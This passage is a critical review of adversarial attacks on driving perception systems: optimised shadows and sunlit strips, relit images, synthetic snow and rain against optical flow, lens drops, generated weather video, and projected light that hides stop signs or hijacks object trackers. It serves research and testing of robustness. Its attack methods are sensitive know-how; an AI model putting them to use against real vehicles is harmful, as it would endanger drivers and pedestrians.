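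A more serious limitation is that the search fitted each shadow to the same 30 frames on which it was scored. The success rate therefore measures in what share of sequences the search could find a harmful shadow when it already had the frames. An attacker would have to choose a shadow for a real sign before the car arrived, and each passing car would record different frames. A fairer test would fit the shadow to one drive past the sign and score it on another. Expectation over transformation might help the shadow work on new frames, but the method doesn't include it.

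The paper also has no baseline of random shadows, which makes natural risk hard to judge. If many random shadows cause long errors, those errors can occur without an attacker. Every search starts with a set of random shadows and stops immediately if one of them works, so the study could have provided a rough baseline without further experiments. The number of searches that stopped at that point would have shown how often a small batch of random shadows contains a harmful one.

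The benefit of the attention term is also uncertain. Adding it raised the success rate by 11 to 19 percentage points, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that disrupting attention makes the errors more persistent. But the formula in their algorithm appears to have the wrong sign. The search keeps the shadows with the lowest loss, and the classification part of the loss is one minus the classifier's confidence in the right answer, which is lowest when the classifier is confidently correct. If the search follows the formula as written, then without the attention term it would tend to keep harmless shadows and succeed mostly by luck, so almost any useful extra term would improve it. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but it makes the comparison weak evidence about attention.

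MohajerAnsari and colleagues drew all their shadows digitally and report no physical trial. The filmed approach by Zhong and colleagues is still the better evidence for real shadows on signs, though it covers far fewer signs.

### Sunlit strips on the road

Shadows on the road can stay in the camera's view longer than shadows on a sign, because they can be tens of metres long. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* studied bright strips of sunlight inside a larger shadow. Many lane detection systems first try to remove shadows from the image, and this step tends to preserve bright areas within them. The system can then mistake a strip with the right shape for a painted lane marking.

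The search again used a genetic algorithm. It drew each candidate strip on an overhead view of the road, transformed the image into the driver's view and ran three lane detectors on it. The score combined the share of the strip that the detectors labelled as lane marking with the number of detectors fooled. Long strips that were about as wide as real markings and nearly parallel to them fooled all three detectors.

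This search used still images, but the length of a strip largely determines how long the error can last. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 2.2 seconds to drive along a 30-metre strip, which is about 65 frames at 30 frames per second. In a driving simulator, the detector accepted a single strip as a marking, but the car stayed in its lane because it relied on the real markings or the kerb as it moved forward. It left its lane only when two parallel strips together looked like a complete lane.

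The effect also occurred outdoors. In a controlled area with sunlight coming through a canopy, a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, followed two such strips into cardboard barriers. The test used only one set-up, with an unusually narrow lane 1.6 metres wide, so it shows that the error is possible on a real surface but not how often it would happen on a public road.

### Changing the light across a whole scene

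Shadows and spots change only part of an image, but since 2025 researchers have also used generative models to change the lighting of a whole photograph. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) described the lighting as three soft-edged lamps, each with a position, brightness and radius. They gave these settings to IC-Light, a diffusion model that redraws a photograph under new lighting, and searched for the ones that most reduced a model's confidence in the right label. They tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 300 photographs of everyday objects.

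On the smallest version, accuracy fell from 97% on the original photographs to 71% under random relighting and 46% under optimised relighting, so random changes caused about half of the drop. The largest version was much more robust, with accuracies of 98%, 93% and 84% in the same three conditions. The older methods had less effect on the smallest version. Zhong and colleagues' shadows reduced its accuracy to 84%, and Hsiao and colleagues' light spots reduced it to 94%.

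Ordinary changes of daylight might not cause a 26-point drop, because the relit images looked less natural than the originals. Liu, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. For the smallest version of CLIP, the originals scored 3.65, the randomly relit images 2.56 and the optimised ones 2.11, which was no better than the shadow attack. IC-Light may also alter textures or small details when it redraws a photograph, which could cause some of the errors. Measuring accuracy on images that IC-Light had redrawn with their original lighting would have helped to separate the two causes.

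They used an evolutionary search because they considered IC-Light non-differentiable. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses gradients computed through the same model. IC-Light consists of differentiable neural network operations, so the obstacle is probably the memory and computing time that the gradients require. Yang and colleagues first adjusted the colours of the light, then changed the image that IC-Light uses as a guide to the lighting. The second step gives the search much more freedom, but the result may no longer match any light that a lamp or the sun could produce.

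*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes a newer attack with a similar problem. Zhao, Hu and colleagues placed a half-transparent coloured triangle on the same 300 photographs, which reduced the accuracy of the four CLIP versions to between 11% and 36%. But their digital search could choose any colour, including ones that darken a pale surface, which added light cannot do. They also report that the attack works with real light, using colours measured through a camera.

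All three of these studies used still images. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) comes closer to finding one light for a whole sequence, although it tested robots, not cars. It searched for a single spotlight setting, fixed across all of a robot's attempts at its tasks. The search had no access to the model's internals and favoured settings that made the robot fail and move far from its intended path. Unlike in recorded video, the robot's mistakes also changed the images its camera captured next.

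### What video relighting makes possible

An image relighting model that processes a video one frame at a time renders exposure and texture slightly differently in each frame, so the video flickers. A test that used this video couldn't separate the effect of the new lighting from the effect of the flicker.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TC-Light*, extended IC-Light to video and reduced the flicker in two stages. The first stage adjusts the colours of each frame as a whole. It uses optical flow to match points in neighbouring frames and penalises colour differences between matched points. It gives less weight to points where the flow is unreliable, for example where one object has passed in front of another. The second stage groups pixels that the flow links across frames and that had similar colours in the original video, then gives each group a single colour. The test videos averaged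 256 frames and included real driving scenes from Waymo and NavSim and simulated ones from CARLA.

Tools like this could show whether a tracker that works at noon also works on the same drive at sunset, with every vehicle in the same place. *UniRelight* (2025), which jointly estimates surface colours and relights a video, suggests using relit footage to train more robust driving models. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) uses relighting to brighten dark images so that a detector can detect objects in them.

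However, *TC-Light* gives an attacker little control. A user describes the new lighting in words, such as "sunset", and cannot specify where a shadow should fall. Its flicker removal also relies on each surface keeping roughly the same colour from one frame to the next. This suits a fixed shadow but could suppress lighting effects that move across surfaces, such as headlights, reflections on a wet road or the shadow of a passing lorry.

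No study described here has used video relighting to search for lighting that misleads a driving system for many frames. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) optimises a change over a whole driving video, but it alters the frames themselves rather than the light in the scene. Ju and colleagues designed a fixed vehicle pattern that looks different from each angle, so that the detected position shifts steadily as the cars move. Glare also changes with the viewing angle and might produce a similar drift, but this is untested.

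Computing time is one likely reason for the gap. Liu, Ruan and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. *TC-Light* needs several minutes per video, so at five minutes each, the same search on one clip would take a single processor about two weeks. Simulators may be a faster way to begin. *ReLumix* (2025), another video relighting method, took its training data from CARLA because the simulator can change the weather while everything else stays the same. Researchers could use the same feature to test a detector and tracker on one drive under many random sun positions, recording the longest run of errors in each before searching for the worst case.

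## Synthetic rain, snow and fog

Snow is harder to add to a video than a shadow on a sign because it consists of thousands of flakes that move separately. A shadow stays on its surface, so one shape is enough to draw it in every frame. Earlier attacks drew weather on single photographs. Schmalfuss and colleagues' snow attack on optical flow uses a renderer that tracks each flake from one frame to the next.

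### Weather drawn one frame at a time

If a program draws 3,000 snowflakes at new random positions on every frame, each frame may look fine as a photograph, but in the video the flakes flash on and off instead of falling. For tracking, this could make snow seem less dangerous than it is. Flakes that hide a pedestrian's head in one frame are gone a thirtieth of a second later, so errors in neighbouring frames are close to independent, and trackers handle independent errors best. For optical flow, it could make snow seem worse than it is, because the network matches points between two frames and these flakes have no match.

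When synthetic snow is drawn without regard to depth, the flakes don't shrink with distance, and some appear in front of a car that should hide them. Fog drawn this way obscures the vehicle ahead as much as the buildings far behind it. Unlike real fog, it doesn't thin as the vehicle gets closer, so a detector that fails in it doesn't get a clearer view.

Schmalfuss and colleagues list eight earlier attacks that imitate weather, all on single images. Only one, a haze attack from 2021, accounted for the scene's depth. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) added fog to mislead a network that steers a car. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) used gradient descent to adjust the properties of the rain until a classifier or an object detector made a mistake. FakeWeather (2022) covered images with masks that resembled rain, snow or hail on the lens. In *AdvRain*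 (2023), Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique point out that applying such masks requires access to the camera's hardware or image memory.

Researchers still publish attacks of this kind. In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised rain on the same 300 everyday photographs that the relighting studies used. The attack reduced the accuracy of four versions of CLIP from 93–98% to 35–58%. But the search could also change the lighting, and its formula lets it halve the brightness of any area away from its simulated lamps. Lighting therefore caused some of the drop, and Hu, Chen and colleagues name it as one of the two main causes.

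### Flakes that move through the scene

Schmalfuss and colleagues work with pairs of consecutive frames. For each pair, their renderer takes the camera's position in both frames and a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at every pixel. It scatters particles at random through the visible part of the scene and gives each one a small greyscale picture from a library. It shrinks the picture for distant particles and adds lens blur for particles that are out of focus.

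Two equations place each particle in the two frames:

q₁ = P(p + a)

q₂ = P(T(p + a) + m + b)

Here p is the particle's starting point in space and m is its own motion between the frames. For snow, m is the same short fall for every flake. T converts positions from the camera's first viewpoint to its second, and P projects a point in space onto the image. The offsets a and b start at zero, and the attack then changes them. Since a is applied before the motion, it shifts the particle in both frames, while b shifts it only in the second.

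For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake that falls 5 centimetres between frames moves 25 pixels down the image if it is 2 metres away, but only 2.5 pixels if it is 20 metres away. The car's motion can shift a nearby flake even further. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car advances 0.46 metres per frame. A flake 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side moves outward by about 150 pixels, while a flake 20 metres ahead and equally far to the side moves by about one pixel.

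The renderer next works out which particles are behind something:

V = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − D)))

The visibility V depends on the particle's distance d and the distance D of the surface at that pixel. It is close to 1 for a particle in front of the surface and close to 0 for one behind it. The constant β sets how abruptly V changes between these values. A yes-or-no test would be enough for drawing, but it would cause the same problem for gradient descent as a hard-edged shadow. Schmalfuss and colleagues use a sharp change to draw the final image and a softer one to calculate gradients.

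For motion blur, the renderer replaces each particle with a row of fainter copies along its path. It then adds the particles to the image in one of two ways:

Additive: new pixel = old pixel + Σ c·o·B

Alpha blending: new pixel = old pixel × (1 − Σ o·B) + Σ c·o·B

B is the particle's picture, c its colour and o its opacity, and the sum is over all particles at that pixel. Only alpha blending lets a particle cover what is behind it. Fog consists of 60 large, faint particles that stay still in the scene.

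Once the particles are in place, the attack minimises this loss:

L = E(f′, g) + Σₜ (αₜ/N) Σⱼ ‖δⱼₜ‖² / dⱼₜ

E is the average endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between two flow estimates. f′ is the network's estimate on the snowy frames, and g is the estimate the attacker wants. Schmalfuss and colleagues set g to zero everywhere, so the search pushes the network's estimate towards zero motion. The second term penalises the offsets a and b, written here as δ, for all N particles j in both frames t, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the distance d allows larger shifts for far particles, whose shifts cover fewer pixels.

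Gradient descent then adjusts the offsets, colour and transparency of every particle. For 3,000 flakes, the offsets alone are 18,000 numbers, compared with six coordinates for a triangular shadow. Because b lets each flake depart from the shared fall, the snow is slightly less coherent over time. The penalty keeps these departures small, and Schmalfuss and colleagues report that people could not tell the optimised snow from random snow.

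### How far the motion estimates changed

The attacks ran on 115 frame pairs from Sintel, a standard optical flow dataset made from an animated film. The table gives the average distance, in pixels, between each network's estimate on the original frames and its estimate under attack.

| Network | Snow | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 21.37 | 21.95 | 22.76 | 2.32 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 18.23 | 19.85 | 19.54 | 3.37 |
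| SpyNet | 9.99 | 8.37 | 8.25 | 2.28 |
| RAFT | 11.20 | 9.53 | 8.72 | 0.92 |
| GMA | 10.90 | 8.22 | 9.39 | 0.97 |
| FlowFormer | 7.22 | 5.82 | 6.41 | 0.73 |

The table's low fog figures are poor evidence that fog is harmless, because random fog changed RAFT's estimates by 3.59 pixels, about four times as much as fog designed to mislead it. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Some of it may arise because the random figure comes from the whole Sintel training set rather than just the 115 pairs. The search for misleading fog was also optimized for zero flow rather than the largest possible change, so it could have removed some of the errors that random fog causes.

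The figures for snow also need care, because they measure how stable the output is, not how wrong it is. Where a flake covers the background, the true motion at that pixel is the flake's, but a network that reports it correctly still scores as having changed its estimate.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also ran the snow attack on the full training set, where it can be compared with random snow and with PCFA. They describe PCFA as the strongest pixel-noise attack on optical flow at the time.

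| Network | 3,000 random flakes | 5,000 random flakes | 3,000 optimised flakes | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 23.42 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 14.62 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 8.67 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 9.81 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 7.91 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 5.53 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Random snow caused between 42% and 71% as much change as optimised snow, depending on the network. Heavier random snow closed most of the gap. On every network, 5,000 random flakes caused at least 78% as much change as 3,000 optimised ones, and on FlowNet2 they caused more. Harmful arrangements of flakes are evidently not rare, at least for optical flow, and an ordinary increase in snowfall has about as much effect as an attacker's control over every flake.

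The ranking of the networks also changes between noise and snow. FlowFormer, the most accurate of the six, was the most affected by pixel noise and the least affected by snow. FlowNet2 was among the least affected by noise but changed the most under snow. FlowNetCRobust, designed to resist adversarial patches, changed nearly as much under snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that accurate networks pick out single flakes and assign the motion to them alone, while cruder ones spread it over the surrounding area. SpyNet was the least affected by noise and did about as well as RAFT and GMA under optimised snow, so their numbers don't really support their claim that it also resists noise but fails in snow.

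The attack works by optimising either the flakes' positions or their colour and transparency. In a separate test with grey particles, random placement changed RAFT's estimates by 3.80 pixels. Optimising only the positions raised this to 8.27, optimising only colour and transparency raised it to 7.39, and optimising everything raised it to 8.32.

### Retraining with random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues then retrained RAFT with random snow on none, half or all of the frames from one version of the Sintel training data. With snow on half the frames, the change under optimised snow fell from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels, and the change under random snow fell from 4.19 to 0.91. The 9.93 figure differs from the 11.20 above because it comes from a newly trained copy of the network.

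Accuracy on ordinary images did not get worse. The error on Sintel's test set fell slightly, from 1.64 to 1.59 pixels on its simpler version and from 3.17 to 3.16 on its harder one. The share of badly wrong pixels on KITTI, a set of real driving images, fell from 5.65% to 5.54%. Snow on every frame gave little extra protection and raised the error on the harder version of Sintel to 3.38. The method also takes little computation, because it needs no search for harmful snow during training.

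Retraining also made the network less sensitive to some other weather. With snow on half the frames, the change under optimised rain fell from 8.02 to 5.96 pixels and under optimised sparks from 8.47 to 5.68. Random fog had the same effect as before. The renderer draws snow, rain and sparks from one library of particle pictures and fog from another, so the network may partly have learned to recognise that library rather than to ignore small moving things in general. Testing the retrained network on film of real snow would help to settle this.

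### From frame pairs to a drive in the snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues offer their snow as a worst case for testing, not as a threat someone could carry out, since in the real world "manipulating weather is clearly impossible". Even as a test, it falls some way short of showing a persistent error in a driving system.

The attack's main limitation is that it treats each pair of frames separately, so the snow in the second frame of one pair need not match the snow in the first frame of the next. To mislead a network for two seconds at 30 frames per second, the search would have to find offsets that work across 60 frames as flakes leave and enter the view. This would take far more computation, and optimising the snow on Sintel's test set could already take several days on one graphics processor.

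Another gap is that none of the six networks detects objects. If a driving system used optical flow to judge speed, a flow estimate that wrongly showed no motion could make a moving car seem stationary, but it would not make a detector miss the car.

The use of film frames is less of a problem for random weather, because Schmalfuss and colleagues repeated those tests on KITTI's road scenes. There, random snow changed RAFT's estimates by 3.08 pixels and random fog by 2.98. Fog did relatively more harm on KITTI than on Sintel, which they attribute partly to the greater depth of road scenes. They tested the optimised attacks only on Sintel, the film.

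### Water and dirt in front of the lens

Drops and dirt on the glass stay at the same pixels from frame to frame, so they could plausibly cause a lasting error. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dirt and insects on a sensor's protective surface as causes of blind spots and dimming.

A small test with real rain comes closest to measuring how long such errors last. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, filmed a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each condition with a camera mounted on the outside of a research car. The detector found the pedestrian in every dry frame but in only 8.3% of the rainy ones. When a jet of air cleared the lens, the figure rose to 41.6%. The jet acts only on water at the lens, so drops there probably caused at least a third of the missed detections,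 assuming it rained equally hard in both rainy recordings.

A tracker would have struggled with the rainy footage. If each frame had an independent 8.3% chance of a detection, a tracker that needs six detections in a row to start a track would almost never start one. Detections probably came in clusters, for example when a drop ran off the lens. In the extreme case, the detector would have found the pedestrian for one stretch of about eight seconds and missed them for the other 92. Sabry and colleagues don't report the length of the gaps between detections, and they used a small, fast detector from 2020. A camera behind the windscreen would also have a wiper to clear the drops in front of it.

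In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) sprayed water on a sheet of glass and moved it around between a camera and pictures on a computer screen for five seconds per picture. The drops fooled a classifier on 54% of Chinese traffic signs and 59% of German ones. These rates are weak evidence of lasting errors, because a single wrong frame in the five seconds counted as a success. At 30 frames per second, a classifier with an independent 0.6% chance of error in each frame would make at least one mistake in 59% of such clips. Training on artificial raindrops lowered the two rates to 27% and 37%.

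Guesmi and colleagues designed a pattern of blurred drops, printed on a clear sticker over the lens, that would be better suited to causing errors that last many frames. Their method searches for one set of drop positions to use on every image of a given class. Twenty drops reduced the accuracy of two image classifiers by more than 40%. A pattern that works on many images of one kind of object might also work on many frames as a car approaches such an object, but the published results are for single images.

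*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated lens dirt, water, soiling patterns and scratches to images from nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. Its dirt generator divides the picture into a grid and places patches at random in each cell. A test for lasting errors would have to keep one layout for the whole clip, since dirt that changes position between frames would flicker as badly as snow drawn frame by frame. For real soiling, many researchers use the WoodScape dataset. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found that information leaked between WoodScape's training and test images and that its outlines of the dirt were imprecise. Dirt detectors' scores on WoodScape may therefore be too high.

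### Weather from video generators

Video generators can now add coherent weather to real driving footage without a depth map or a model of each flake. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. An image model applied frame by frame would make the weather flicker, as it does with relighting, but a video model processes all the frames of a clip together, so the weather in each frame depends on the others. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model often failed to produce any falling rain or snow without the parts that link frames.

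The full model takes a clear video and six numbers, which set the strength of cloud, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and settled snow. Training it requires pairs of videos that differ only in the weather. Nobody can film the same traffic in both sunshine and snow, so Lin and colleagues made pairs with a graphics engine and an image generator. They then trained a second model to remove weather and used it to produce clear versions of real storm videos.

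In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on real bad weather. They start with 7,000 real videos of it, make an artificial clear version of each, and train a model to recover the original. In later rounds the model produces better clear versions for its own training. The generated videos include water splashing from tyres, reflections on wet roads and wipers crossing a wet windscreen, all of which are hard to simulate with particles. Each training clip has 50 frames at 25 frames per second. That is slightly too short to test whether a tracker with the cautious settings described earlier would lose an object, because at that frame rate the tracker needs 5 detections to create a track and 50 missed frames to delete it.

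These videos are risky for testing perception because the generator may change the traffic along with the weather. If a detector misses a pedestrian in generated snow, the snow may have hidden them, or the generator may have removed them. Ning and colleagues try to prevent this by rewarding the model when lanes, vehicles and pedestrians keep their outlines. This raised the average overlap between outlines before and after editing from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. They calculate the reward on clips whose weather stays about the same, since bad weather makes outlines harder to find.

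*AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its generator detailed line drawings of vehicles, pedestrians and signs but only rough sketches of the background, so it can change the scenery. On the rainy part of the test, a detector scored 34.4 out of 100 on the original frames and 29.3 on generated ones. Hu, Zhou and colleagues treat such drops as a measure of how much the generator damaged the scene, but someone testing the detector could easily mistake the five-point drop for an effect of the weather.

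Other faults could mislead a test. Lin and colleagues say that their model doesn't always preserve text, which rules out many tests of sign reading. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) shows lanes that bend inconsistently over time in videos generated from written descriptions. In an example from *What-If World* (2026), a generated car brakes on a frozen road almost exactly as it does on a dry one.

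Nobody appears to have published a search for generated weather video that misleads a perception model. *Challenger* (2025) generates adversarial driving videos, but it optimises the movements of other vehicles. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which combines computer graphics with a video generator, mentions diagnosing perception failures only as a possible future use. An obvious first step would be to search over the six numbers that control the model by Lin and colleagues, which would take few trials. This could find the most misleading mixture of fog, rain and snow, but not the most misleading arrangement of snowflakes, which depends on the noise the generator starts from. Optimising that noise would give an attacker much more freedom, but the search might then succeed by altering a pedestrian instead of the snow.

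### Benchmarks of ordinary bad weather

Benchmarks without optimisation come closer to the weather that cars meet. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) extended the particle renderer to longer paths and to pairs of cameras. They applied 20 kinds of disturbance, five of them weather, to videos from another computer-generated film. They adjusted most disturbances to alter the images by a similar amount, so that the effects would be comparable. The table shows the change in pixels for the five networks also in the earlier study.

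| Network | Rain | Snow | Fog | Frost | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 63.71 | 39.79 | 1.74 | 7.22 | 0.45 |
| SpyNet | 18.20 | 12.08 | 5.20 | 6.97 | 2.72 |
| RAFT | 42.41 | 7.16 | 1.97 | 8.37 | 0.92 |
| GMA | 33.00 | 5.30 | 0.84 | 8.13 | 0.36 |
| FlowFormer | 11.13 | 7.92 | 0.86 | 8.18 | 0.68 |

Rain affected RAFT by far the most, whereas in the earlier study random rain affected it less than random snow. The new renderer blends particles differently and lights them from the scene, so the choice of renderer seems to matter as much as the type of weather. Rain and snow changed RAFT's estimate by more than one pixel over similar shares of the image (39% and 37%), so the high average for rain must come from very large errors in some places.

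Frost affected all five networks almost equally, probably because it sits on the lens and doesn't move in the image. Any network that tracks the frost, however accurate, will estimate no motion there, so its estimate will differ from the original by about as much as the scene behind the frost was moving. If this explanation is right, better flow networks may handle falling snow but not a dirty lens.

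Optical flow is only indirectly related to driving, but Hu, Zhou and colleagues report scores on real nuScenes footage that give a rough idea of how a camera-based detector performs in real conditions. It scored 35.5 overall, 34.4 in rain and 18.0 at night, about half the overall score. The small drop in rain seems to conflict with the test by Sabry and colleagues, in which rain hid a pedestrian for most of the recording. But the nuScenes figure averages over many scenes and degrees of rain, and the detector had rainy scenes in its training data. A few clips with a badly wet lens could have little effect on that average.

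Planning results are even harder to interpret. On nuScenes, the end-to-end driving model *World4Drive* (2025) had a collision rate 63.7% lower at night and 68.8% lower in rain than LAW, an earlier model. These relative improvements don't show how much more dangerous rain remains than dry weather. Like the detector scores, they also don't measure how long each error lasted. The nuScenes annotations track each object through a scene, so researchers could calculate the longest run of missed frames for every vehicle and pedestrian in real rain and in dry weather, without simulation.

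## Patterns of light projected onto signs, vehicles and roads

Projected light, unlike weather, is easy to aim and time. An attacker can switch it on for one car, and nothing remains on the sign once they switch it off. Researchers have used it to make classifiers misread a real sign during almost all of a car's approach. However, their cars were slow and close to the sign, and they ran most of the tests in dim light.

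### Why daylight weakens a projection

A projector, like the lamp in the earlier example, can only brighten a surface. With the camera's exposure included, the recorded brightness in each colour channel is roughly

I = eρ(a + p)

where e is the exposure, ρ is the surface's reflectance for that colour, a is the ambient light and p is the projected light. The person with the projector controls only p.

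The surface's colour also limits which colours a projector can produce on it. Red paint absorbs most blue light, so a blue beam barely changes it. In the *SLAP* experiments, the red part of a stop sign could only be made to look different shades of red, while the white parts could also look blue. A sticker can be black or white anywhere on the sign, but a projector can make a mark look dark only by brightening everything around it.

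The range of colours a projector can produce shrinks as ambient light increases. The projector in *SLAP* put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. This makes the surface 7.7 times as bright as it would be without the projector under 120 lux of ambient light, 2.3 times as bright under 600 lux, and only 1.04 times as bright on a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux. The camera also shortens its exposure in brighter light. If exposure time is inversely proportional to ambient light, the recorded change is proportional to the ratio of projected to ambient light, so doubling the ambient light halves it. In these tests, the exposure fell from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 at 600 lux, so the same projected light would register only about a quarter as strongly, other settings being equal.

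The equation leaves out gloss, texture and the camera's colour processing. To account for these, *SLAP* projected a range of colours onto the sign, filmed the results and fitted a small neural network to them. Given the colours of the surface and the projected light, the network predicts the colour that a camera will record. It is also differentiable, so a gradient-based search can use it to choose among the colours that the projector can produce.

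### One pattern for the whole approach

In the camera's view, a pattern from a fixed projector moves and grows with the sign, so it stays consistent from frame to frame without extra effort from the attacker. Like a shadow, it still has to work at every distance and angle, and as the camera adjusts its exposure.

*SLAP* built the pattern from coarse, single-coloured squares because fine detail would disappear at long range. It used expectation over transformation, as in the shadow searches, and included only sizes at which the model would normally recognise the sign. If the pattern works from the first of these sizes, a tracker never starts a track for the sign.

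In the indoor tests, the team knew each model's internals. They filmed a real stop sign from 1 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN had to detect the sign in the whole picture, while the classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN received images cropped to the sign. The table shows the share of frames in which each model failed to recognise it.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
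|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

Separate results in the same paper show the same trend but higher rates at 600 lux, 69% for LISA-CNN and 13% for GTSRB-CNN.

The team concludes that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, roughly the light at sunrise or sunset on a clear day. That limit is too high for Mask R-CNN, which had mostly recovered by 300 lux. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which the projected light doesn't change. But it took up to 14 times as long as YOLOv3 to process a frame, which makes it less suitable for driving.

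An attacker without access to the model would need even dimmer conditions. Patterns computed for YOLOv3 fooled Mask R-CNN in 73% of frames at 120 lux but in only 4% at 300 lux. Google's commercial image-recognition service was easier to fool. With patterns computed for either detector, it missed the sign in every sampled frame at 120 lux and in 66% to 72% of sampled frames at 300 lux. The figures for Google's service cover only distances of up to 6 metres, because it missed most unaltered signs further away.

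For the drive at dusk, *SLAP* reused patterns computed indoors. It measured the results from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. Both classifiers failed throughout, and the two detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames. At the test speed of 10–15 km/h, a car covers those 11 metres in 2.6 to 4 seconds, or about 80 to 120 frames at 30 frames per second. At 50 km/h it would cover them in 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames. It is harder to judge how the detectors' misses would affect a tracker, because *SLAP* reports detection rates by distance, not how many frames in a row the detectors missed or found the sign. If the correct detections were consecutive, there could have been enough of them to start a track.

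The projector also works only within a limited distance of the sign. It was about 2 metres away in these tests, but the team calculated that more powerful projectors could produce the same effect from 7.5 or 13 metres. Ordinary headlights made no noticeable difference. The team did not test full-beam headlights, which would weaken the pattern, arguing that drivers rarely use them in the urban areas where most stop signs stand.

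### Projecting onto a car

A pattern projected onto the back of a car bends with the bodywork, and the distortion looks different from each viewing angle. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) added this distortion to the search. They modelled it with thin-plate splines, which warp an image smoothly so that selected points move to specified positions.

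They tested the attack indoors on a one-tenth-scale car, with a camera sliding past at various angles. YOLOv3 missed the car in every frame, but only at 100 lux, within a narrow range of distances and no more than 7.5 degrees to either side. At the shortest distance, the average miss rates over the full range of angles are much lower.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no projection | YOLOv3, with projection | Mask R-CNN, no projection | Mask R-CNN, with projection |
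|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

Mask R-CNN often missed the model car even without the projected pattern, so the attack raised its error rate by only 20 percentage points at 100 lux. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the pattern than without it.

The scale model also understates how much light a projector would need on a real road. Zhou and colleagues treat their distances of 1.5 to 2.5 metres as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres on a road. But a full-sized car has 100 times the surface area of the model, so a projector would need about 100 times the light output to make the same pattern equally bright.

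They accept that the attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector, which in practice means parked cars and traffic cones, but argue that even a few seconds of missed detections could have severe consequences. That is plausible, but they measured only the detectors' output, so the experiment doesn't show what a driving system would do.

### Leading a tracker away from its object

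Projected light can also mislead the tracker directly. In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2022) attacked Siamese trackers, which follow an object by its appearance. Such a tracker stores a picture of the object and compares it with the area around the object's last known position. It then produces a heatmap of where the object probably is and draws a box there. The next search starts from that box, so one wrong position makes another more likely.

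AttrackZone first identifies the surfaces in view that can take projected light, which excludes the sky and glass. It then searches for a faint pattern that, when projected onto those surfaces, shifts the tracker's heatmap towards a false position. If a Kalman filter would correct the shift, the attack discards the pattern and tries another. It can also divide a large shift into smaller ones that resemble ordinary movement. The attacker aims to move either the box of a vehicle ahead out of the car's path or the box of a harmless object into it.

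Muller and colleagues report that AttrackZone achieved its goal 92% of the time across edited video, simulation and real projections combined, usually within 0.3 to 3 seconds. With real projections, the success rate averaged 89% for patterns computed in advance and 81% for patterns computed on the spot. Computing on the spot produced only 2.5 patterns per second instead of 30, so the scene often changed before the pattern did. The samples were small, with nine precomputed attacks for each of three trackers and between 5 and 11 real-time ones.

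The street tests took place at night, but other lights, such as the tail lamps of the car ahead, still caused half of the failures with precomputed patterns by washing out the projection. In successful real-world attacks, the patterns were spread over about 62% of the camera's picture on average.

An attack meant to move the tracker's box off an object counted as successful once the box no longer overlapped the object's original region. The results therefore show how quickly the tracker failed, but not how long the error lasted.

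A more basic objection is that driving systems don't usually rely on Siamese trackers, which follow a single object that a person or another program has already selected. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes tracking by detection as the predominant method in driving, because vehicles and pedestrians constantly enter and leave the view. Muller and colleagues argue that commercial systems extend Siamese tracking by running one tracker per object, and that their attack would work the same way on each, but they leave testing this to future work.

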